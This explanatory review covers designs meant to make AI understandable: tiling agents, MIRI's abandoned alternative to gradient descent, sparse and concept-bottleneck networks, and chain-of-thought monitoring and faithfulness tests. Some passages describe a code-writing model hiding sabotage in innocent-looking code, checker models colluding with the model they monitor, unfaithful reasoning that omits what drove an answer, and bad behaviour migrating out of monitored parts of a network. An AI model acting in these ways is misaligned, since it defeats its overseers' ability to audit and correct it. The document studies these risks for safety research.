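This matters for understandable designs because people may understand the first version of a system perfectly and still know little about the fifth. They need a reason to think that whatever made the first version safe will survive each change. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, much as one tile pattern can repeat across a floor.

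### Partial solutions

Löb's theorem still allows some kinds of self-trust. *Working through a small tiling result* describes a small change that lets a program accept an exact copy of itself. The paper's example is a program that must always accept chocolate, but the same argument applies to one that must protect seedlings in a greenhouse. Call a program good if it protects the seedlings and, for every successor it accepts, $T$ contains a proof that the successor is good. The program accepts a successor only when it finds such a proof. To accept its own copy, it has to prove that the copy protects the seedlings and that $T$ contains a proof of goodness for every successor the copy accepts. The second part follows from the copy's acceptance rule, so the program never has to assume that provable statements are true.

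The fix is fragile because the same program would reject a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, even though people who trust $T$ would consider that successor just as safe.

Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximize expected utility, because Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities. Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, then for any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy gives the same behaviour without the rewriting. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, they have to assume that its decisions never work against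 each other. They present all their results as sketches.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory and computer science, and proposes two replacements. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

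None of this gives developers a way to make a language model keep its good conduct through another round of training. A language model can act without a formal proof, so the theorem doesn't stop it from approving a successor. But it may approve a bad one, so developers still need some assurance that carries over from one version to the next.

### MIRI's attempt to replace gradient descent

In 2017 MIRI started a more practical project alongside Agent Foundations. Soares described three themes:

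- Finding new low-level foundations for optimization that would be transparent and alignable from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent.
- Working out parts of cognition that people could recognize as cognition when they looked at them, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI or ignoring everything that networks do.
- Running experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computational environment.

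The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and tested its ideas by building software. The new algorithms had to be broadly applicable, as gradient descent is, but Soares wasn't trying to match machine learning on speed or convenience. He said they would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

Under its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, MIRI kept most technical results private unless someone decided to release them. Writing for outsiders took time, and researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew nobody would publish the conversation. MIRI also worried that its results might help other people build dangerous systems. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of a discovery that would be safe to publish. It replaces a number such as 1.4142 with a lower and an upper bound, which makes errors visible but doesn't speed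 anything up. His contrasting example was probability theory, which can't recognize a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own work would resemble.

By late 2019 the team thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was inherently too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. They stopped partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff kept trying to rescue the work, and MIRI later turned mainly to policy.

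Such a design may still exist even though MIRI's project failed. Another team might succeed with the same theory if MIRI carried the project out badly, or with a different theory if MIRI's was wrong. MIRI was also a small organization, spending slightly more than $7.4 million on all its activities in 2020. Because it never published the technical details, outsiders can't work out what went wrong or easily continue the work.

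The failure is much better evidence about tractability. The people who believed most strongly in this approach had chosen the problem themselves, and after about three years they concluded that they were unlikely to finish in time. Anyone starting again now has less time than they had and must compete with far more capable trained networks.

### Having language models write the AI

A newer proposal, *Constructability* by Segerie and Gédéon, would have trained language models write an AI as ordinary code. They would submit each change as a pull request, a proposed edit that people and other programs review before it becomes part of the system. If a program for scoring job applications started to penalize women, a reviewer could find and delete the lines responsible, whereas a developer would usually have to retrain a neural network with the same fault.

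Their best example is Stockfish, a chess program that played at a superhuman level for years before its developers added a neural network in 2020. By Segerie and Gédéon's count, it stayed at about 14,000 lines of code from version 1.0 to version 10, while its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, rose from 2748 to 3528. On the Elo scale, a player with a lead of $d$ points should score

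$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 780 points gives 0.989, so version 10 should take about 99% of the points against version 1.0.

This is good evidence that a program can improve enormously without getting much longer, but weaker evidence that people understood the improvements. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes automatically, which can show that a change wins more games without showing why. Chess also has fixed rules and an obvious measure of success, yet the developers eventually found it worthwhile to add a neural network.

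Segerie and Gédéon tried their method on a task that suits networks better, recognizing photographs of daisies and similar flowers. They divided "flower" into parts such as petals, leaves and stems, trained a tiny network to recognize each part, and combined the results. They could replace the petal network with another one, trained separately, without a noticeable loss of accuracy, which is encouraging for repairing one part at a time. On a set in which half the pictures showed the flower, the whole system was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary small network. They also had to sort the image segments by hand because the language models they tried were too unreliable.

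Conjecture, an AI company, proposed a related approach called cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps people can follow. Like constructability, it depends on being able to combine understandable parts into a larger system that people still understand. Segerie and Gédéon say Conjecture was more interested in building a powerful language model this way, whereas their own plan favours many specialized programs.

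### What better programmers change

Segerie and Gédéon argue that people may have given up on plain code too early because programming is slow. IBM's question-answering system Watson took about 15 people five years. Google's code base took perhaps 600,000 years of work. According to a forecast they quote, a model in 2030 could do the equivalent of 1.8 million years of work. Nobody has tried to write a Go program by hand with that much labour.

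Some results already support part of this argument. In one experiment, researchers spent two hours writing a scoring rule to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the backflip was less elegant than one learned from about 900 human judgements. A later system, Eureka, used a language model to write scoring rules, and these worked better than rules written by human experts. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that has language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It produced a rule of a few lines that assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google valued the rule partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

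Both systems worked on tasks that a computer could score. Eureka's readable code covers only the scoring rule, and the robot still learns its movements by training a network. Better programming models remove the shortage of labour, but they don't show that a readable program for general conversation or scientific research exists. Segerie and Gédéon accept that this is the main uncertainty, and say one test would be to beat GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

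The other difficulty is trusting the programmer. A model capable of writing such a system would itself be a trained network that nobody fully understands, so Segerie and Gédéon would confine it to a laboratory and release only its code, after a thorough audit. A commenter on the proposal cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which people compete to write innocent-looking programs that secretly do something malicious. Entrants have disguised sabotage as an honest mistake, so an auditor may have to find every bug to be sure of finding the deliberate ones. Strict coding rules would help by banning the constructions that best hide mistakes. Segerie and Gédéon's working assumption is that this kind of deep deception can be neglected, which makes the plan much easier but sets aside the danger that MIRI most wanted a new design to prevent.

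### When there is too much code to understand

A program may be hard to understand because of its size, even if nothing in it is deliberately hidden. Mayer's *Goal: Understand Intelligence* proposes designing the algorithms of intelligence by hand. In a discussion of it, a critic compared a network of 100 million weights that classifies images with 5 million lines of Python that do the same job using a million meaningless variable names. The critic thought the Python would be only slightly easier to understand. A hundred reviewers, each reading 400 lines an hour, could finish it in about three weeks and still not know what most of the variables stood for.

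The critic argues that programmers will never finish if they have to type in every fact, such as that tyres are black. If the program learns facts from data instead, it will fill up with entries like "entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483 with probability 0.36", and its goals will refer to entities that nobody has named. Ordinary machine learning is already like this, because people completely understand the training code but not the weights.

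Architectures that store their thoughts as a graph have the same problem. *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture* describes a design, not yet a working system, that keeps a large store of concepts and copies the relevant ones onto a "stage" representing the current scene. Each concept is a point, and links show how the concepts affect one another. The stage also holds the agent's current objective. For example, a hungry agent's general aim of finding food might appear there as the aim of reaching a piece of fruit it can see. An engineer who knew what the points meant could look at the stage and see what the agent was trying to do. But the agent adds new concepts as it learns and defines them only by their links to older ones. It would also probably use a neural network to perceive the fruit.

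Mayer replied that even a graph of unnamed entities would be progress, because researchers would at least know what form the knowledge took. Developers who understood the learning algorithm could then restrict what it produced. Many programmers avoid "goto", a command that makes a program jump to another line, because programs without it are easier to follow. They can enforce that rule without knowing what a program is for. Mayer hoped to find similar rules for learned knowledge, perhaps one that would keep a system from reasoning about human psychology when its task didn't require it.

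The critic doubted that any rule about the form of knowledge could separate advising a person from manipulating one. An algorithm that can work out how an engine behaves can also work out how people behave, and both kinds of knowledge may be stored in the same way. Mayer had not found such a rule, but researchers can look for one using existing kinds of graph, without building a new kind of AI. The critic recommended doing this before building one, because a new design that learned far more efficiently than today's networks might run on cheap hardware, and many more people could then build a dangerous system before anyone knew how to align it.

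## Networks built so that their computation can be read

Another approach still uses gradient descent to set the weights. Because ordinary networks are so hard to read, developers restrict the network in the hope that whatever it learns will take a form people can follow.

### Storing three features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, so researchers can't read a network one neuron at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, explains how neurons can end up responding to several features. A network can represent each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs. If the directions don't have to be at right angles, the network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

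Suppose a greenhouse network has only two neurons but must track frost, a broken pane and an open door. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{frost} = (1,\,0)\qquad \text{pane} = (-0.5,\,0.87)\qquad \text{door} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

When several features are present, the network adds their directions. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two outputs by that feature's corresponding number, adds the results, and sets any negative total to zero.

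| What is present | Outputs of the two neurons | Reading for frost | Reading for pane | Reading for door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken pane | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frost and broken pane | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is present, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are. But if each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide only about three times in 10,000. A network with one neuron for frost, one for the pane and none for the door would be wrong 100 times in 10,000. In this example, superposition makes fewer mistakes as long as each feature is present less than half the time.

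The first neuron's value is −0.5 for both a broken pane and an open door, so an engineer can't tell from that neuron alone which one the network has detected. Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer and may track far more features than that.

*Toy Models of Superposition* found that its small networks switched abruptly between storing features in superposition and not doing so, and that the features' directions formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. It cautioned that nobody knew how much of this applied to real networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, says that superposition lets a model represent more concepts with limited computing power. If so, a network built to keep its features apart will probably need to be larger or do less.

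### Anthropic's early attempt

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic changed the simple function that each neuron applies to its input. In their version, SoLU, the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If four neurons in a SoLU layer receive 4, 1, 1 and 1, they output about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. A feature that relies on one strong neuron keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread thinly over many neurons almost vanishes. Training therefore tends to give important features their own neurons. When people inspected neurons without knowing which network they came from, more of the SoLU neurons seemed to represent something recognisable. Using SoLU hardly reduced the network's performance.

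To keep that performance, however, the team had to add a step that rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size. This step amplified faint patterns, which brought back some of the features that SoLU had suppressed. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some features easier to read by hiding others more deeply.

### Removing most of the connections

Three years later, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each table and sets the rest to zero. If it may keep two weights in a row of 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2, the row becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. The limit tightens gradually, usually over the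 first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remains. A network with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

The team then looked for circuits, meaning the smallest parts of a model that can do a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and did the following for each:

1. They attached a switch to every node. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes numbers. Switching a node off holds it at its average value over the training text.
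2. They used gradient descent to set the switches, with a penalty for wrong answers and a penalty for every node left on. They kept the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
3. They reversed the test by switching off only the nodes in the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task became much worse, so the model did depend on those nodes.

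Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to read.

### A complete circuit

The simplest circuit they published closes a string of text in Python. After `print("hello` the model should choose a double quote, and after `print('hello` a single one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works like this:

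- An early layer writes two numbers at the position of the opening quote. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other gives the type, and is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
- A later layer contains an attention head, a part that moves information between positions in the text. It multiplies a number from the last position (the query) by a number from each position (the key), and gives more weight to positions where the product is large. It then takes a weighted average of a third number (the value) from those positions. Here the query is constant, the key is the quote detector and the value is the quote type.
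- The average therefore nearly equals the type of the opening quote, and its sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other positions. Attention weights are proportional to $e^{\text{query}\times\text{key}}$, so the opening quote gets $148/(148+10)$, or about 94% of the weight. If the value at the opening quote is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, and the value is 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.94 or −0.94 respectively.

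Researchers can also use such an explanation to predict a model's mistakes, as a second circuit shows. This circuit decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. Suppose each mark is 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. The same two brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, so it closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause this error, and the lists did, even in the full model with every node switched on. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method.

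### Passing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck adds a readable layer near the end of a network and leaves most of the network unchanged. In the original version, the network scores an input on human-named concepts, then predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the scores. A greenhouse network might give a photograph 0.9 for "ice on leaves" and 0.1 for "wilting", and the owner could see how much each score contributed to a frost warning. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to language models that classify or generate text, and scaled it to classification datasets of more than 500,000 examples.

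The start-up Guide Labs has taken this approach furthest with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from Mediterranean cuisine to sarcasm. An automated pipeline named the concepts. In a blind test, people rated how well each name fitted the words associated with its concept. The pipeline's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

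Just before Steerling-8B predicts a word, a module splits the network's internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = k + u + \varepsilon$$

Here $k$ comes from the named concepts, $u$ comes from about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$, the residual, is whatever remains. The model's last step is linear, so each word's score is the sum of the contributions from these three parts. If "frost" scores 10, for example, named concepts such as "weather reports" might contribute 6, unnamed concepts 3 and the residual 1.

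On average, concepts account for 87.6% of the size of these contributions. That figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person could read. People can name some of the unnamed concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of them, including one for British spelling and one for broken characters.

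### How information gets around the concepts

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes the module as forcing every prediction "through human-interpretable concepts", but the residual is an exception. Madsen and colleagues tried a version without the residual, but the model lost so much ability that they put it back.

Madsen and colleagues define the residual as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts would always add up to $h$, even if the concepts were random directions with random names. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the names are right or that the model relies on the concepts. A commenter in the forum discussion *Steerling-8B* raised a similar worry, that training the concept scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the labelled concepts driving its decisions. Madsen and colleagues do encourage the model to use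 its concepts by randomly deleting parts of the residual during training.

Information can also leak into a named concept. In the team's example, the score for "sports" also carries information about a person's gender. Changing the score still has the predicted effect on the output, but the name "sports" no longer describes everything the score contains. To limit this, the team often replaced the model's scores with the correct labels early in training, which leaves no room for extra information. They had to phase this out because correct labels aren't available when people use the model. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but their measure detects only linear relationships, and the overlap still rose sharply in the last third of the main training run. A later change to the penalty reduced it.

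The larger gap is in explaining how Steerling-8B selects concepts. The concept module accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters, and the rest form a mostly ordinary network that determines which concepts to activate. An engineer may learn that "medical advice" contributed to an answer without learning how the network arrived at that concept. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

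### Whether readable models have to be worse

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation added to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use it instead. An explanation that is wrong in one case in ten is hard to accept when a court is deciding whether to release someone.

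Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts, estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict this about as well as COMPAS does. She suggested that many problems have a large number of almost equally accurate models, and that at least one of them is likely to be simple.

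This is convincing for data with a few meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. Text has no such columns, and a model that writes well about any subject needs an enormous amount of knowledge, so there may be no short equivalent. Having many equally good models is also a problem because two of them can give contradictory explanations for the same input, as Madsen and colleagues note.

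Two recent works extend Rudin's claim to language models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) offers a general theory for deriving readable designs and reports that language models built on it match equivalent opaque ones. It calls the trade-off between readability and performance an artefact of design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026), a summary of the Steerling report, describes the loss in performance as a fixed amount that doesn't grow with model size. The evidence comes from small models trained with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power.

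I don't think the fixed offset is settled. In a model with 10 million parameters, the concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters, which puts the smallest readable models at a disadvantage and makes the larger ones look as if they are catching up. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this distortion. They did not train a matching opaque model on the same data as Steerling-8B, so nobody has directly measured the offset at that size.

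Comparisons with other models are only a rough substitute. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size average about 58. It beats LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, which used about twice as much computing power. But LLaDA 8B, which like Steerling-8B generates text by filling in blanks, scored 61.8 with about twice the computing power. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of the gap to a training schedule that blanked out too much of the text and to a shortage of mathematics and code, neither of which is related to readability.

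The drawback of the weight-sparse models is much clearer. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on everything else, and scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

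| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 8 billion parameters |
| What people can read | Individual connections in circuits for small tasks | Contributions of concepts to each output |
| Measure of readability | Circuits about 16 times smaller at equal loss | 87.6% of contributions come from named or unnamed concepts |
| What remains hard to read | Most of the model outside the circuits studied | The residual and the network before the concept module |
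| Alignment tax | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | A small loss in ability on small models; unmeasured at full size |

Both are far from the frontier. Steerling-8B took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train. Meta reported using 500 times as many, $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and that model is no longer close to the best. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

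### From one circuit to the whole model

The quote-closing circuit comes close to the standard MIRI set in 2017, since people can say what each part does and why the parts together give the right answer. But it covers only one choice between two tokens. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day. At nine edges a day, one person would need more than 4,000 years to interpret a model with 10 million nonzero weights. AI systems could do much of this work, as the team hopes, but people would then have to trust the systems' explanations or find a way to check them.

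The same parts also do other jobs. The main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and closing a quote uses nine. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training text. The bracket circuit has 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217.

Explanations of separate circuits may not combine into an explanation of the whole, either. The bracket circuit counts opening brackets, and the team made it miscount by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment, which Python ignores. A correct count requires identifying comments, so anyone who studied bracket-counting only on code without comments would miss the problem.

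The tests are also weaker than they could be. They switch a node off by fixing it at its average value, whereas a stricter test replaces its value with values from unrelated texts. If a node doesn't matter, neither change should do much harm. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass the strictest tests.

Some evidence suggests that readability extends beyond a few chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. This makes it more plausible that a small model could be explained piece by piece, but it doesn't settle whether a much more capable model could be. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that such models do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can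 capture.

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other ways to design readable networks, such as dividing them into explicit modules. Any of these might work better than sparse weights or a concept layer, but each would raise the same question about combining the parts.

### Whether a readable model is easier to align

Understanding helps with alignment if developers can find what causes bad behaviour, recognise it as bad, and change it without breaking something else. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) claims to do this with Steerling-8B. When a prompt leads the model to write instructions for an explosive device, an auditor looks up which concepts contributed and suppresses them without changing the weights. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says such control can replace thousands of safety training examples.

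The measured effects of this sort of control are more modest. Madsen and colleagues pushed the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for its quality and for how strongly it expressed the concept. The first version averaged 1.02 on a combined score, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never activated however hard the team pushed. Further training that included responding to such pushes raised the score to 1.15. The tests did not measure how well the method removes concepts, which is what safety usually requires.

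Removing a concept by subtracting it from the model's output also raises the scores of words that point the opposite way. When the team subtracted a concept for publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They fixed this by lowering only the scores of words associated with the concept. This may well stop a model from writing about explosives, but it is less likely to stop one that pursues a bad aim through ordinary words, because "transfer the money on Friday" uses the same vocabulary whether the transfer is honest or not.

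To address the dangers that worry MIRI, developers would have to find a goal inside a model, and neither team has shown how to do that. A circuit that closes quotes has no meaningful goal, and a concept called "deception" might activate when a model is only writing a spy novel. Gao and colleagues suggest studying narrow but important behaviours, such as deception and goal-seeking, by training a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one on just those tasks. If that worked, engineers could learn which connections to examine long before anyone understood the whole model.

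Even then, if developers keep penalising a readable sign of bad behaviour during training, gradient descent can either remove the behaviour or move it to a part of the network that nobody reads. SoLU's suppressed features came back through the rescaling step, and Steerling-8B still has its residual. It would be safer to keep some readings out of training and use them only to check the finished model.

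## Systems that reason in readable text

Steerling-8B's developers had to add readable concepts to its network. Many language models already write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, because this helps them solve harder problems. Anyone with access to this chain of thought can read it without special tools, but how much it reveals depends on whether the model needs the text to reach its answer.

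### Why long reasoning has to go through the text

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. One pass through the network therefore allows only a limited number of steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Wider layers don't raise this limit, but they let the network do more independent work at once. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a network can do four at once, then two, then one, so it needs only three rounds.

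Other calculations are harder to split up. Take the rule "square the number, add 7 and keep the last two digits". Starting from 4 and applying it nine times gives

$$4 \to 23 \to 36 \to 3 \to 16 \to 63 \to 76 \to 83 \to 96 \to 23$$

Suppose a small network has three layers and each can apply the rule once. A single pass gets from 4 to 3 and no further. If the network writes down the 3 and reads it back in, it can carry on:

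| Pass | Number at the start | Worked out in the three layers | Number written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 23, 36, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 16, 63, 76 | 76 |
| 3 | 76 | 83, 96, 23 | 23 |

A transformer also keeps its internal results from earlier positions in the text, and later positions can look them up. This doesn't remove the limit, because a layer can look up results only from the layers below it. The first layer at one position can't use what the third layer worked out at the previous position unless the network turns that result into a token and reads it as input. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought.

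If a network has $L$ layers that each do one step, and it writes $T$ tokens before its answer, then

$$\text{dependent steps} \le L\,(T+1)$$

In the example this is 3 × (2 + 1) = 9. Real layers don't each complete exactly one step, but a longer calculation still needs more tokens. The architecture therefore limits how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down, regardless of what the model has learned.

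A model that reasons in text could in principle give words its own meanings, which people might not understand. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learn from a huge amount of human writing and tend to use language as people do. The text may also leave out some of the reasoning, since the model still does some work in each pass that it doesn't write down.

### Text that the answer depends on

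A greenhouse assistant might have the rule "run the heater below 3 degrees" and a reading of 2. It can compare the two numbers in one pass. If it writes "The reading is below the limit, so I'll turn on the heater", the sentence may be accurate, but the assistant could have made the same decision without writing it.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to think out loud and its tendency to do so. The small network can't do the nine-step calculation without its notes. The greenhouse assistant only tends to write a reason, and a change in training could remove that tendency without making it worse at running the heater.

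One way to tell the difference is to change the text. If someone replaces the first note, 3, with a 4, the remaining six steps lead to 76 instead of 23. A model that then answers 76 is using the note. An answer of 23 is harder to interpret, because the model either didn't need the note or corrected the mistake.

### Early proposals for readable reasoning

MIRI was interested in written reasoning before developers trained models to produce it at length. MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which aimed to build a dataset for training language models to write down their thoughts. MIRI hypothesized that such models would be easier to understand and perhaps more capable, though greater capability was not the goal. It offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of the dataset and another $1 million for anyone who could show they were able to build a larger one.

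MIRI closed the project in May 2024. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*, recalled that MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about solving alignment in time but had found this idea relatively promising, though still a long shot. Four months later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length in text. Developers had a commercial reason to build something close to what MIRI had wanted for safety.

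In 2022 the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed externalized reasoning oversight, which means getting a model to do its real reasoning in text and then checking that text for signs of harm. She suggested using many different models as checkers, including smaller ones and ones with different training. She accepted that this would not remove all the risk, because the checkers might coordinate with the model they were checking.

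The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, made a broader argument in 2023 about language agents. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to do different parts of its thinking, and stores its goals in ordinary language. One that looked after a greenhouse might keep these notes:

- Goal: keep every seedling alive until April.
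- Memory: the heater blew a fuse on Tuesday.
- Plan: shut the vents at dusk and run the heater at half power.

The owner of a language agent can read its goal and change it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent behaves as though it has beliefs and desires and makes plans based on them, so people can predict it much as they predict one another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the rise of language agents should reduce people's estimates of the probability of a misalignment catastrophe, if AGI arrives, by about a factor of ten.

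This is an advantage over the network that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, which had no file where an engineer could have found the mistake. But a language agent follows its notes only as far as the model behind it does. If someone replaced that model with one of the GPT-4o versions that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code, the goal, memory and plan would read the same, but the agent might act on them quite differently. A factor of ten also seems like a lot to credit to the notes unless the most important reasoning happens in them rather than inside the model.

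### Testing the text against the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this in Claude models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later paper on the same question, they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and reworded it. In the nine-step example, cutting the text after the first note should prevent the small network from reaching 23, while writing "three" instead of "3" should make no difference.

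*RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that argues for a wrong answer. A model that relies on its written reasoning should then give that wrong answer, which the paper calls being "faithfully wrong". After adjusting for differences between individual models and tasks, the paper found no clear relationship between accuracy and faithfulness (correlation 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). A high test score is therefore not evidence that a model's stated reasoning determines its answers.

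Other tests leave the reasoning alone and add a hint to the question. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* gives the example of a Stanford professor indicating that the answer is A. The researchers compare how often the model switches to A with how often it switches to the other options. If it switches to A on 40 questions and to each of the other options on about five, roughly 35 of the 40 switches are due to the hint. The researchers also check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

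Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. According to *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a commentary on their results, the models failed to acknowledge the hints most of the time, and in many cases almost always. How often they did so varied with the type of hint. Claude never mentioned working out the answer from code in the prompt, but it sometimes mentioned following a visual pattern, which DeepSeek's R1 almost never did.

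A single percentage for each model would hide much of this variation. *Lie to Me* reviews work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Reasoning training also seems to matter. R1 and two other reasoning models were all substantially more faithful than models without such training, though this comparison used only one kind of hint on one set of questions.

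### What a missing hint shows

The hint results are strong evidence that a chain of thought is not a full record of what influenced the answer. Even so, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret a model. The figure was 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems, where people might rely on such an explanation to decide whether a machine is safe.

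An explanation can leave something out without being false, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint tests assume a network's internal calculation can be turned into a neat step-by-step story. A network does too much work in parallel to list in a few paragraphs. Similarly, a person explaining why they bought a house may not mention that it was sunny the day they saw it, even if the sunshine helped persuade them.

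In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed treating the reasoning text as a tool. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* compares the text to a scratchpad that a model uses when a task requires memory or planning. If this comparison is right, researchers should not expect a model to write down that a professor favours answer A, because the model can use that fact in a single pass.

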